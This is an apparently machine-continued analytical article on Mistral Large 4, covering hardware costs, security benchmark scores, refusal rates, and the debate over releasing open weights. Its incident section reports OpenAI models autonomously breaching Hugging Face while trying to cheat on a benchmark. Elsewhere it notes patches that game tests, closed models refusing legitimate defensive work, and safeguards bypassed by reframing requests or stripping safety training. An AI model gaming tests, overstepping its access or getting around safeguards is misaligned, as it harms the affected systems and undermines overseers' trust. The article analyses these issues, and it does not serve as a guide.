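Large 4 is a better deal for existing Mistral customers. Mistral Medium 3.5 costs $1.04 per index task and scores 5, while Large 4's medium mode costs 37 cents more and scores 23. The final model also has more room for long documents and sessions, accepting about a million tokens at once, up from 524,288 in the preview.

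### Running it on four GPUs

People who run the weights on their own machines do not pay Mistral's API prices, but they still benefit from the reduction in tokens because the same hardware can complete more tasks per hour. The smallest configuration Mistral describes is the quantised version on four Nvidia B200 or B300 GPUs.

Mistral has released compressed versions of earlier models in NVFP4, a four-bit number format from Nvidia. Large 4's compressed version probably uses it too, since both of these GPUs can calculate in it directly. NVFP4 divides the parameters into groups of 16 that share a scale factor, and rounds each parameter to one of a few multiples of that factor. With a scale factor of 0.05, for example, a parameter of 0.137 becomes 3 × 0.05, or 0.15. Each parameter takes 4 bits and each group takes another 8 for its scale factor, which averages 4.5 bits per parameter, or about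 590 gigabytes for the whole model.

Four B200s have roughly 720 gigabytes of memory in total, and four B300s have about 1,100. Loading the model leaves about 130 gigabytes free on the B200s and about four times that on the B300s. The spare memory holds the intermediate results for text the model is working on, so it limits how many long sessions can run at once. A team with many developers will want B300s, or more than four GPUs. At 8 bits per parameter, the model takes up 1,050 gigabytes. It would barely fit on four B300s and would need about eight B200s to run comfortably.

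Compression also makes the model faster because the GPUs have less data to read from memory. To produce a token for a single user, they must read all 52 billion active parameters, which take up 104 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 29 gigabytes at 4.5 bits.

The rounding errors lower performance somewhat, and Mistral's notes on earlier models suggest where. For Large 3, Mistral reported a drop in performance on inputs of more than 64,000 tokens and advised using the 8-bit weights for those. It also saw a slight loss on images, probably because it had tuned the compression mainly on text. For Small 4, it warned of weaker results on long inputs. If Large 4 behaves the same way, the four-GPU version will be weakest in long coding sessions, where the final model improved most. A session of 130 steps at 1,000 tokens each passes 64,000 tokens halfway through. The published scores may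 come from a more precise version, so buyers have good reason to test the compressed one on their own long tasks before relying on them.

Owning or renting the hardware saves money over Mistral's API only if the hardware is busy enough. If four suitable GPUs rent for $20 an hour (an assumed price), they have to process about 50 million tokens an hour, at the usual mix of cached and new tokens, to match the API's blended price of $0.40 per million. A large company running coding agents all day might reach that volume, but a small team that uses the model only during office hours would pay several times the API price.

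## Results on finding and fixing software vulnerabilities

The final model scores 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, level with the better of Z.ai's two models and behind DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It scores 79% on CyberGym-E2E, one of the index's three tests, which is the highest among the open models in the comparison. But the preview had already scored 82% on what appears to be the same test, so there is little sign that the extra training improved this skill.

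### What the Cyber Index measures

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index on 25 September, eleven days before Mistral's preview, to compare how well models support a company's own security team. The models work from a program's source code. They look for flaws, show that the flaws are real, and repair them without breaking anything else. None of the tests involves building a working exploit. Version 1 combines three of them:

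- CWE-Bench-AA, from the company Collinear AI, has 120 tasks. The model gets an open-source project and a described area of concern, and has to find the flaw there and patch it. The tasks cover all ten categories of the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of the most serious risks in web applications.
- DeepsecBench-AA comes from Vercel, a web hosting company. The model searches application code, and the score depends on how its findings compare with a list that experts have verified.
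- CyberGym-E2E-AA covers memory-safety bugs in C and C++ projects. Its 131 tasks, one per project, come from a larger public collection by researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere.

Collinear and Vercel keep their tasks private, so developers can't train on them. The CyberGym-E2E data is public, and Artificial Analysis uses 131 of its 920 tasks, which leaves 789 similar ones that any developer could legitimately train on.

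### From a crash to a working patch

Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) built the full test in *CyberGym-E2E* from bugs that OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously checks open-source software, had found in 139 projects. The median project has about 613,000 lines of code, and the median official fix changes seven of them. In the main version, the agent gets the code and the tools to build it, but no hint about where the bug is. It must submit an input that triggers a bug and a patch that repairs it. An attempt succeeds if it passes three automated checks, much like those for the security training tasks described earlier: the input must crash the original program, it must no longer crash the patched one, and the project's own tests, which the agent cannot edit, must still pass. A fourth check records whether the patch also stops the crash that OSS-Fuzz originally found, but it doesn't affect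 the result, since large programs often contain several bugs and repairing a different one is still useful. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed the first three checks on 66% of the tasks and the fourth on only 22%. A high score therefore shows that a model can find and repair some bug in a large program, which is easier than finding the one that a security team is worried about.

Finding the bug is harder than fixing it. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the crashing input, it produced an acceptable patch 87% of the time. Without that input, it found a crash in 68% of the tasks and then completed nearly all of those. Removing a spending limit of $10 per task raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 38% to 63%, so scores from different set-ups are not comparable, even on identical tasks.

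Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of passing patches guard the spot where the program crashed but leave the underlying defect in place. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that benchmark scores often don't reflect this difference. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, security researchers at 1Password, required each patch for six complex flaws to close every known way of exploiting the flaw and leave the program's behaviour otherwise intact. Two leading closed models rarely met this stricter standard. Neither study tested Large 4, but an engineer would be wise to review its patches too.

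### Ahead of Z.ai, behind DeepSeek

At the release, Mistral charted the Cyber Index scores of seven open models. The table adds the reported CyberGym-E2E scores. A dash means the model was not in that comparison.

| Model | Cyber Index | CyberGym-E2E | Implied average on the other two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% | 76% | 47.5% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 56% | – | – |
| Mistral Large 4, final | 51% | 79% | 37% |
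| GLM-5.3 Flash | 50% | 74% | 38% |
| Kimi K3 | 41% | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 36% | 29% | 39.5% |
| Beam 1.0 | 34% | – | – |

The last column is an estimate. It assumes that the Cyber Index is a simple average of its three tests, as the Coding Agent Index is. For Large 4, that gives

$$\frac{3 \times 51 - 79}{2} = 37$$

and rounding could move each estimate by about a point either way.

Large 4 leads DeepSeek on CyberGym-E2E by 3 points, or about four of the 131 tasks. If each model had one attempt per task, this is a tie, because the margin of error for new tasks is about 10 points. DeepSeek's 6-point lead on the whole index is slightly better evidence. If DeepsecBench is about as large as the other two tests, the index's margin of error is roughly 5 points for a rerun of the same tasks and 7 for new ones. DeepSeek is probably the stronger model for this work, and the estimates suggest that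 its advantage, about 10 points, is in application code. Much the same is true of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which Mistral left out of its claim about DeepSeek and Z.ai.

On the published scores, the claim holds against Z.ai's models. Large 4 is level with GLM-5.3 Flash, since the gaps of 1 and 5 points are both within the margin, and it beats GLM-5.3 by 15 points on the index. That 15-point lead is Mistral's clearest security win over a Chinese model, but all of it comes from CyberGym-E2E, where GLM-5.3 scored strangely lower than the smaller Flash. If GLM-5.3 had matched Flash's 74% on that test, its index score would be 51%, the same as Large 4's. On the other two tests, GLM-5.3 appears to be at least as good as Large 4.

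Large 4's 17-point lead over Beam needs no such caution.

Mistral's results are weaker on a test with a different design. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) has agents look for flaws in 100 purpose-built web applications and interfaces without seeing the source code. Each target has four stages, and an agent must prove all four to solve it. In the results of 25 November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had solved 21, MiMo-V2.6-Pro 12, each GLM-5.3 model 8, and Large 4 3. None of these models refused a task. Chance could explain the gap between 3 and 8, but not the gap between 3 and 21. DeepSeek's whole run cost $33, compared with $104 for Large 4.

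BB Arena sells training material for AI security, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models still have plenty to learn. It also lists the model only as "Mistral Large 4.0", which could be either version, although the weights had been out for almost four weeks. Still, its results fit the estimates in the table. Large 4 seems to be best at memory bugs in C and C++ and weaker at the flaws typical of web applications. It would therefore be more useful to a company that maintains a video decoder than to one that mainly runs an online shop.

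### Did the extra training help?

Mistral wrote at the release that more reinforcement learning had brought "massive improvements" in both coding and defensive security. It supported the coding claim with the rise in the model's Terminal-Bench score, but the one apparent before-and-after comparison on security shows a small fall.

Mistral called the preview's 82% "the highest of any model" on a Cyber Index test of reproducing and patching a real vulnerability. CyberGym-E2E is the only test in the index that fits this description. The final model scored 79%, or about four fewer tasks, which is well within the variation between two runs, so performance most likely didn't change. There was also limited room for improvement, since GPT-5.4 patched only 87% of the bugs in the full collection even when given the crashing input.

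The small fall could also have other causes. Mistral trained the final model to think more briefly, and the final model declines slightly more malicious requests than the preview did. Either change would explain the whole difference if it made the model fail four more tasks, but nothing published shows that it did.

The whole index would be a better guide to progress, because any large gains are probably on its two private tests. However, the text of Mistral's announcement ranks the preview "among the top five models globally" without giving a percentage, and the 51% is the final model's score. The preview's score can't be worked out from its rank, especially as DeepSeek apparently updated its model eleven days after the preview. If the preview had scored 45%, for instance, its average on the two private tests would have been about 27%, and a rise to 37% could fairly be called massive. If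 it had scored 51%, the index would show almost no gain from the training. Downing reported in October that the preview's best independent result was on a cyber test, which suggests that the model was already strong.

A change of test version is an unlikely explanation here, unlike with the Coding Agent Index. The Cyber Index was less than five weeks old at the release, and there is no sign of a second version in that time. Collinear did revise the test behind CWE-Bench-AA, but *CWE-bench v2* (Gonzalez, 2026) announced the new edition on 3 November, after Mistral had published its scores.

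The preview also solved 37 of the 40 security-competition exercises in Cybench (93%). With so few exercises, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 80% to 97%. Mistral does not appear to have published a Cybench score for the final model, and a rerun would show little because the final model could solve at most three more exercises.

The extra training may have made the same security work cheaper. The final model costs about half as much as the preview on general tasks, which would matter to a security team scanning many projects. But Mistral announced a different improvement.

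### How refusals change the rankings

The preview outscored every other model on the reproduction test. Mistral explained that several leading closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored near zero because they refused the task.

If a model declines a share *r* of the tasks and solves a share *s* of those it attempts, then

$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,s$$

A model that could solve 90% of the tasks but declines 95% of them scores 4.5%. The closed models' scores are very unlikely to reflect a lack of skill, since their predecessors, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored 66% and 63% in Shi and colleagues' experiments. "The highest of any model" therefore means the highest among models that did not decline most of the tasks.

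Refusals on this test also lower the overall index. The index weights its three tests equally, so a model that scores zero on CyberGym-E2E can't exceed 67%, whatever it scores on the other two. A model that scores 60% on both of those ends up with 40%, behind Large 4, despite being much better at finding flaws in application code. Large 4's position relative to closed models is therefore weak evidence of their relative skill. Refusals affect the comparison with DeepSeek much less, because a model that scores 76% cannot be declining many tasks.

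Evaluators handle refusals differently. Artificial Analysis plots "safety blocks" separately from successes, so readers can see when these blocks caused a low score. Vals AI, another testing company, counts a provider's refusals as failures and marks the affected models. BB Arena omits a model from its ranking if refusals stopped it in more than 10 of the 100 applications, which currently excludes 11 configurations. The same closed model could therefore rank near the bottom of one table and be missing from another. The separate Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, which helps distinguish policy from skill.

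### GLM-5.3's 29%

By the same arithmetic, if GLM-5.3 is as skilled as GLM-5.3 Flash, refusals would explain its 29% score only if it declined about 61% of the tasks, or roughly 80 of the 131. Its count of safety blocks on this test would show whether it did, but Mistral's chart contains only the scores.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the original CyberGym, which tests finding and reproducing bugs but not patching them. Z.ai's figures deserve the same caution as Mistral's. Even so, a model that does well on CyberGym should not score very poorly on a test whose hardest part is so similar.

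It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 was willing to do the tasks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and they measured how easily an attacker gets around GLM-5.3's refusals. Benchmark requests are plain and don't try to get around refusals, so a model with weak safeguards could still decline them. In Mistral's own tests, GLM-5.3 declined most openly malicious requests. BB Arena provides stronger evidence against the refusal theory, because the model refused none of its 100 tasks, although they look more like an attack than CyberGym-E2E does.

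The remaining explanation is the set-up. GLM-5.3 uses nearly twice as many tokens as Large 4 on coding tasks, and its BB Arena run cost about ten times as much as that of GLM-5.3 Flash. A limit on time or money could have stopped GLM-5.3 while Flash finished, much as the $10 limit held back Claude Opus 4.6. A faulty connection between the model and the agent software could have had the same effect. On the present evidence, either is somewhat more likely than refusals. Whatever the cause, the 50-point gap between Large 4 and GLM-5.3 is poor evidence that Large 4 is the better security model, although a team planning to use GLM-5.3 in the same set-up would have good reason to worry about the gap.

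### What defenders need

Mistral presents closed models' refusals as a reason to use its own product. It writes that defending software often starts with proving that a flaw is real, which closed models' safety filters can block. Attackers get around the filters, so refusals may hinder defenders more than attackers. Mistral adds that losing access to a model during an incident can itself become a serious security risk.

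During the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, which Nolan recalls, staff had to switch to a Z.ai model, for example, because Anthropic's models refused their requests. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased OpenAI model carried out the attack autonomously while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, using at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

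This supports the case for models that do legitimate security work, and for having one that nobody else can switch off. It is weaker support for Large 4 in particular, because the model that helped was Chinese and Large 4 did not exist yet. The Cyber Index also doesn't cover incident response, though Artificial Analysis plans to add it. Mistral says Large 4 was useful in internal testing for analysing malware and writing detection rules, which is closer to what Hugging Face needed, but it gave no scores for this in the text of its announcement.

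Maier concedes that Mistral's argument has some merit, but replies that the 82% partly reflects refusal policy, not just skill. Both can be right, depending on what the reader wants to know. A security team choosing a model now should count refusals as failures, because a model that declines the job is no use for it. Anyone asking whether Mistral has caught up with Anthropic or OpenAI should exclude the refused tasks, but the reproduction test then provides almost no evidence about Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

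Some defenders can also use models through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber or Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Mierczuk and colleagues used both for their patching experiments. A team with this access may run into fewer refusals and can use a more capable model. It still depends on the provider's rules and servers, and Hugging Face's experience is a reason to arrange a backup before an incident. Going by the published scores, DeepSeek is a better backup than Large 4, unless the team mainly maintains C and C++ code or wants a European supplier.

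## Refusals of harmful requests and safeguards after release

The skills that let Large 4 prove a security flaw is real would also help someone exploit it, so Mistral wants the model to do defensive work but refuse to help with attacks. Mistral reports that the final model refuses an average of 96.6% of harmful cyber requests, up from about 95% for the preview, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Both figures apply to the model as Mistral built it, but anyone can now modify the released weights.

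### How a model learns what to refuse

Mistral has not explained how it taught Large 4 to refuse, but the usual method has two steps. The developer first shows the model many requests, each with a good answer, which is sometimes a refusal and sometimes full help. Pairs of similar requests, one harmless and one harmful, are especially useful. In the first, a user might ask the model to reproduce a crash in a copy of an image library and fix it. In the second, a user asks for help using the same flaw against a company's server. The two requests use nearly the same words and differ only in the target and whether the user has permission. A model that sees only the harmful requests tends to learn that words like "exploit" call for a refusal, and then also refuses to help people defend their systems.

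Reinforcement learning then adjusts the boundary, often with a second model that scores each answer against a written policy. Suppose that helping with a legitimate request earns 1 point, refusing earns 0, and helping with a malicious request costs *c* points. If a request has probability *q* of being malicious, helping earns on average

$$(1-q) - cq$$

which is better than refusing only if $q < 1/(1+c)$. With a penalty of 4, training pushes the model to refuse anything more than 20% likely to be malicious. With a penalty of 9, the threshold falls to 10%. A higher penalty stops more attackers but also more defenders, unless the model gets better at telling them apart. It has only the conversation and the output of its tools to go on, and an attacker can lie about having permission.

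Unlike these trained refusals, the moderation filters on a provider's servers can block an answer even when the model does not refuse, and the provider can change them without retraining anything.

Mistral's figures most likely measure refusals the model learned in training. Mistral credits the results to the model's "built-in guardrails" and compares it with other open models, which a tester can run without any provider's filter. Mistral doesn't state in the chart's caption whether API moderation was on. If it was, a downloaded copy would refuse less often than the chart shows.

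### What the 96.6% measures

Mistral took the cyber-related prompts from three public collections, all dating from 2024:

- **JailbreakBench** has 100 harmful requests in ten equal categories, one of which is malware and hacking. It also has 100 harmless requests on matching themes.
- **StrongREJECT** has 313 harmful requests in six categories. None of the categories is specifically about computers, so Mistral must have picked out the relevant prompts itself. The standard scoring also grades how useful an answer would be to a wrongdoer, because a model that doesn't refuse may still give a useless answer.
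- **AgentHarm** has 110 harmful tasks for agents with tools, each in four versions, which makes 440 prompts. Cybercrime is one of its 11 categories. It also includes harmless versions of the tasks.

The chart does not give the number of prompts. JailbreakBench would contribute 10 and AgentHarm about 40 if its categories are equal in size, so the total is probably near 100.

| Model | Refused | Let through, per 1,000 requests |
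|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, final | 96.6% | 34 |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 95% | 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 94% | 60 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% | 130 |
| Gemma-4-31B (Google) | 84% | 160 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51% | 490 |

The share of harmful requests that Large 4 let through fell by roughly a third, from about 5% to 3.4%. On a hundred prompts, that is a difference of one or two answers. Even in the most favourable case, where the final model refused everything the preview refused, it would take six extra refusals to rule out chance with 95% confidence. A gain of 1.6 points produces six only if there are about 375 prompts. The result is even less certain if Mistral gave the three collections equal weight and ran each prompt once, because a single JailbreakBench prompt would then move the average by 3.3 points.

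Large 4's lead over Kimi K3 is also too small to establish on so few prompts. Its lead over GLM-5.3 is probably real, and its leads over Gemma and DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost certainly are. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro is older than the V4.1 Flash in Mistral's other charts for the final model, so the refusal chart leaves out both open models that beat Large 4 on the Cyber Index. Mistral's wording, "the highest we measure among open models", is accurate but covers only four rivals.

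Security training can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, but refusals didn't fall here, which may be the more useful finding. Mistral probably either included requests that the model should refuse in this training or had trained the refusals well enough beforehand.

### High scores and weak safeguards

A high refusal rate does not guarantee effective safeguards, as two of the rivals in the chart show. Kimi K3 refuses 94% of these prompts, but Callahan (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* that a joint British and American government assessment, published on 23 July, found that its safeguards failed to stop it from taking part in offensive cyber operations. GLM-5.3 refuses 87%, but Anthropic's researchers concluded that it had no meaningful safeguards.

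The likely reason is that most benchmark prompts are short and openly malicious. An attacker doesn't have to reveal malicious intent, and much of the work in a real operation looks like ordinary administration or testing. The benchmarks are also public and more than two years old, so any developer can train on similar requests.

Attackers can also keep trying. If each of 20 different requests had an independent 3.4% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would succeed is

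$$1 - 0.966^{20} \approx 50\%$$

compared with about 64% for the preview. Real attempts are not independent, and getting an answer is not the same as getting a useful one, but a low failure rate per request offers limited protection against a persistent user.

Mistral's earlier models are another reason for caution. *Hannibal Mistral*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a family of them, including Large 3 and Medium 3.5, failed to refuse harmful requests after a simple change in framing. The post adds that the models' default safety had improved somewhat over the previous six months. The test didn't include Large 4, which may have improved a good deal, but a 96.6% refusal rate on plain requests doesn't show whether it would refuse reframed ones.

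### Whether legitimate users get refused too

A model can reach a 100% refusal rate on harmful requests by refusing everything. Mistral writes that Large 4 does legitimate defensive work "without unnecessary refusals", but gives no rate of wrongful refusals for either version. Mistral could easily have measured this, since JailbreakBench and AgentHarm both include harmless counterparts to their harmful requests.

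Other results suggest that wrongful refusals are uncommon. The final model solved 79% of the CyberGym-E2E tasks, so it can't have declined more than 21% of them. BB Arena recorded no refusals from Large 4 on its 100 web applications, which implies a rate below about 3% for similar work. The legitimate purpose is fairly clear in both tests, though, and an engineer who pastes in a suspicious file with a one-line question gives the model much less evidence of one.

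Small changes in wrongful refusals matter because most security requests are presumably legitimate. If a provider receives 100,000 security requests and 1% are malicious, raising the refusal rate for malicious requests from 95% to 96.6% stops 16 more of them. If the wrongful refusal rate rose by 0.1 percentage points at the same time, the provider would also refuse 99 more legitimate requests. That could still be worthwhile, because one successful attack can do more damage than many wrongful refusals, but judging it requires the refusal rates for both malicious and legitimate requests.

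### The misuse Mistral saw

Maier writes that, in its release post, Mistral reported some cyber misuse in live traffic and said it was adjusting its guardrails. In *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) writes that Mistral noticed Large 4 could potentially help people carry out real attacks, but that the model refused attempts to attack live targets in the traffic that Mistral monitored. According to Antipov, the company plans to keep refining the safeguards.

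The two accounts are compatible. People evidently tried to misuse the model, and it refused at least the attempts that Mistral recognised as aimed at live systems. It is unclear whether anyone got help with less obvious requests, and neither account includes the number of attempts. A user who describes a real target as a test system may also get past both the model's own judgement and the monitoring.

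The admission of potential "uplift", meaning help beyond what an attacker could manage without the model, matters more than the refused attempts. It means Mistral released the weights knowing that the model might be useful to attackers. Antipov adds that Mistral is preparing a separate variant for vetted corporate partners, who may test only their own systems or those whose owners have explicitly agreed.

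Mistral can refine the safeguards on its own API at any time, and every API user gets the change at once. For the released weights, it can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Legitimate companies might switch to get other improvements, but someone who prefers the older safeguards can keep using the October copy indefinitely. Mistral can also monitor only its own servers, so it can't see the kind of live traffic that revealed the misuse when others run the model.

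### The dispute over release

Maier points out that none of the refusal figures measures how Large 4 behaves once someone undoes its safety training. The provider's filters are not included with the weights. Mistral also cannot reverse the release, because deleting the files from Hugging Face would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

Mistral replies that the same permanence protects defenders. Pierre Stock told Nolan that, besides refusing legitimate work, closed models may limit how much a customer can use them. At the preview, Mistral wrote that open weights let organisations do advanced security work "under their own policies". This benefits a hospital or a bank, but attackers can also set their own policies for using the model.

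In Begeek's *Avec Le Chonk, Mistral place le contrôle des données au premier plan* (2026), Stock argues for giving defensive capabilities to as many people as possible, as quickly as possible. Asked about worries over uncontrolled AI agents, he calls security a hard but solvable problem and does not deny the risk. His argument for speed is strongest if defenders adopt the model faster than attackers do and can fix flaws as fast as they find them. A large company with a security team might manage both, but a small one that runs old software and has nobody to install patches gains little from the model, and an attacker could still use it to find the company.

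The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military* reports that Mensch told a French commission of inquiry that Mistral's models or Chinese ones could find the same vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos. If the capability is already that widespread, withholding one more model would achieve little. But a company that sells its model to defenders as equal to Mythos can't easily dismiss it as nothing new when critics ask about attackers.

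Both sides' arguments are weaker because better open models exist. Attackers who want an open model gain little from Large 4, except perhaps for memory bugs in C and C++. Defenders already had capable models that nobody could switch off.

The comparison somewhat favours Mistral because defenders and attackers choose models differently. Stock suggested to Nolan that Chinese models might face future export controls, and that a developer could adjust a model to leak a company's secrets. He offered no evidence in that interview that any Chinese model does this, and he has an obvious interest in people suspecting it. But many banks, ministries and defence companies won't use a Chinese model whatever the evidence, while criminals are unlikely to care where their model comes from. Large 4 therefore probably adds more options for defenders than for attackers. This argument applies to a model of Large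 4's ability, and would be much weaker for one well ahead of every other open model.

A compromise would be to release the weights in stages, first to vetted defenders and then to everyone once test results met stated conditions. Mistral's three-week preview resembled the first stage, but the company had promised the public release in advance.

### Evidence of misuse

Criminals have already used Mistral's models. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes tools sold in 2025 that helped users write phishing emails and malicious code and learn to hack. One relied on a Mistral model and another on xAI's Grok. The case shows demand for such tools, but not that they made attacks more successful. The criminals also did not depend on open weights, since the seller of the second tool had built it on top of Grok.

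Risky Business' more recent *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* concludes that open models help experts carry out attacks and find vulnerabilities faster, but that attackers can't just ask a model to run an entire campaign. It cites an independent evaluation in which the open model Kimi 2.5 competed well with leading closed models on structured cyber tasks. It also interprets a recent warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as an admission that governments can no longer confine these abilities to well-meaning users.

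However, in the most concrete attack described in the same article, a single hacker used two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies with partly automated attacks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) likewise finds that a method for running autonomous attacks has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic first documented the method in November 2025 in a suspected state-sponsored campaign.

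These cases show that provider safeguards fail too, but they can't show that closed models cause more harm than open ones. Anthropic can examine misuse of its own service, close accounts and publish a report. An attacker who runs an open model on private hardware leaves no usage record for the developer to examine, so public cases will tend to involve closed models even if criminals use open ones just as often.

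Large 4's size is some protection, since few amateurs have four data-centre GPUs, but it is less of an obstacle to organised crime. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how ready-made phishing kits and ransomware platforms already let people with little expertise carry out attacks that once required a lot of it. A criminal group could rent the hardware and sell access to an altered model in much the same way.

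In the five weeks since Large 4's release, no public report appears to have linked it to an attack. That is mildly reassuring, but the period is short, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act allowed the release but imposes duties on Mistral. Since August 2025, it has required developers of new general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also prepare technical documentation, unless they release the model under a free and open-source licence. Large 4 probably doesn't qualify for that exception. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses, and Mistral requires one from companies that offer the model as a service.

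Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whatever their licence. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Mistral has not published a total for Large 4, but its hardware allows an estimate. Each Blackwell GPU can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second at 16-bit precision, so 5.5 million GPU-hours give

$$5.5\times10^{6} \times 3{,}600 \times 2.5\times10^{15} \times u \approx 5\times10^{25}\,u$$

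where *u* is the fraction of that speed the training actually achieved. Large 4 crosses the threshold if *u* is above roughly 20%. Large training runs often reach 30% or more, though mixture-of-experts models can be less efficient. The model is therefore probably over the line, especially as the extra reinforcement learning counts towards the total.

If Mistral Large 4 counts as a model with systemic risk under the EU AI Act, Mistral must notify the Commission, test the model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties would have begun with the public preview, since offering a model through an API counts as putting it on the market. An attempted attack that the model refused would probably not be a serious incident, because the term generally means actual harm, such as disruption to critical infrastructure.

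Mistral has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. For models with systemic risk, the code requires companies to assess offensive cyber risk, set limits on acceptable risk beforehand, and report to the Commission's AI Office. Mistral may therefore have had release conditions that it did not make public. It does not appear to have announced whether it treats Large 4 as a systemic-risk model. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026 but does not appear to have announced any action over the release.

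The Act does much less to restrict someone who removes the safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing safety training takes far less. Ordinary criminal law still applies to anyone who uses the altered model in an attack, but the police have to find them to enforce it.
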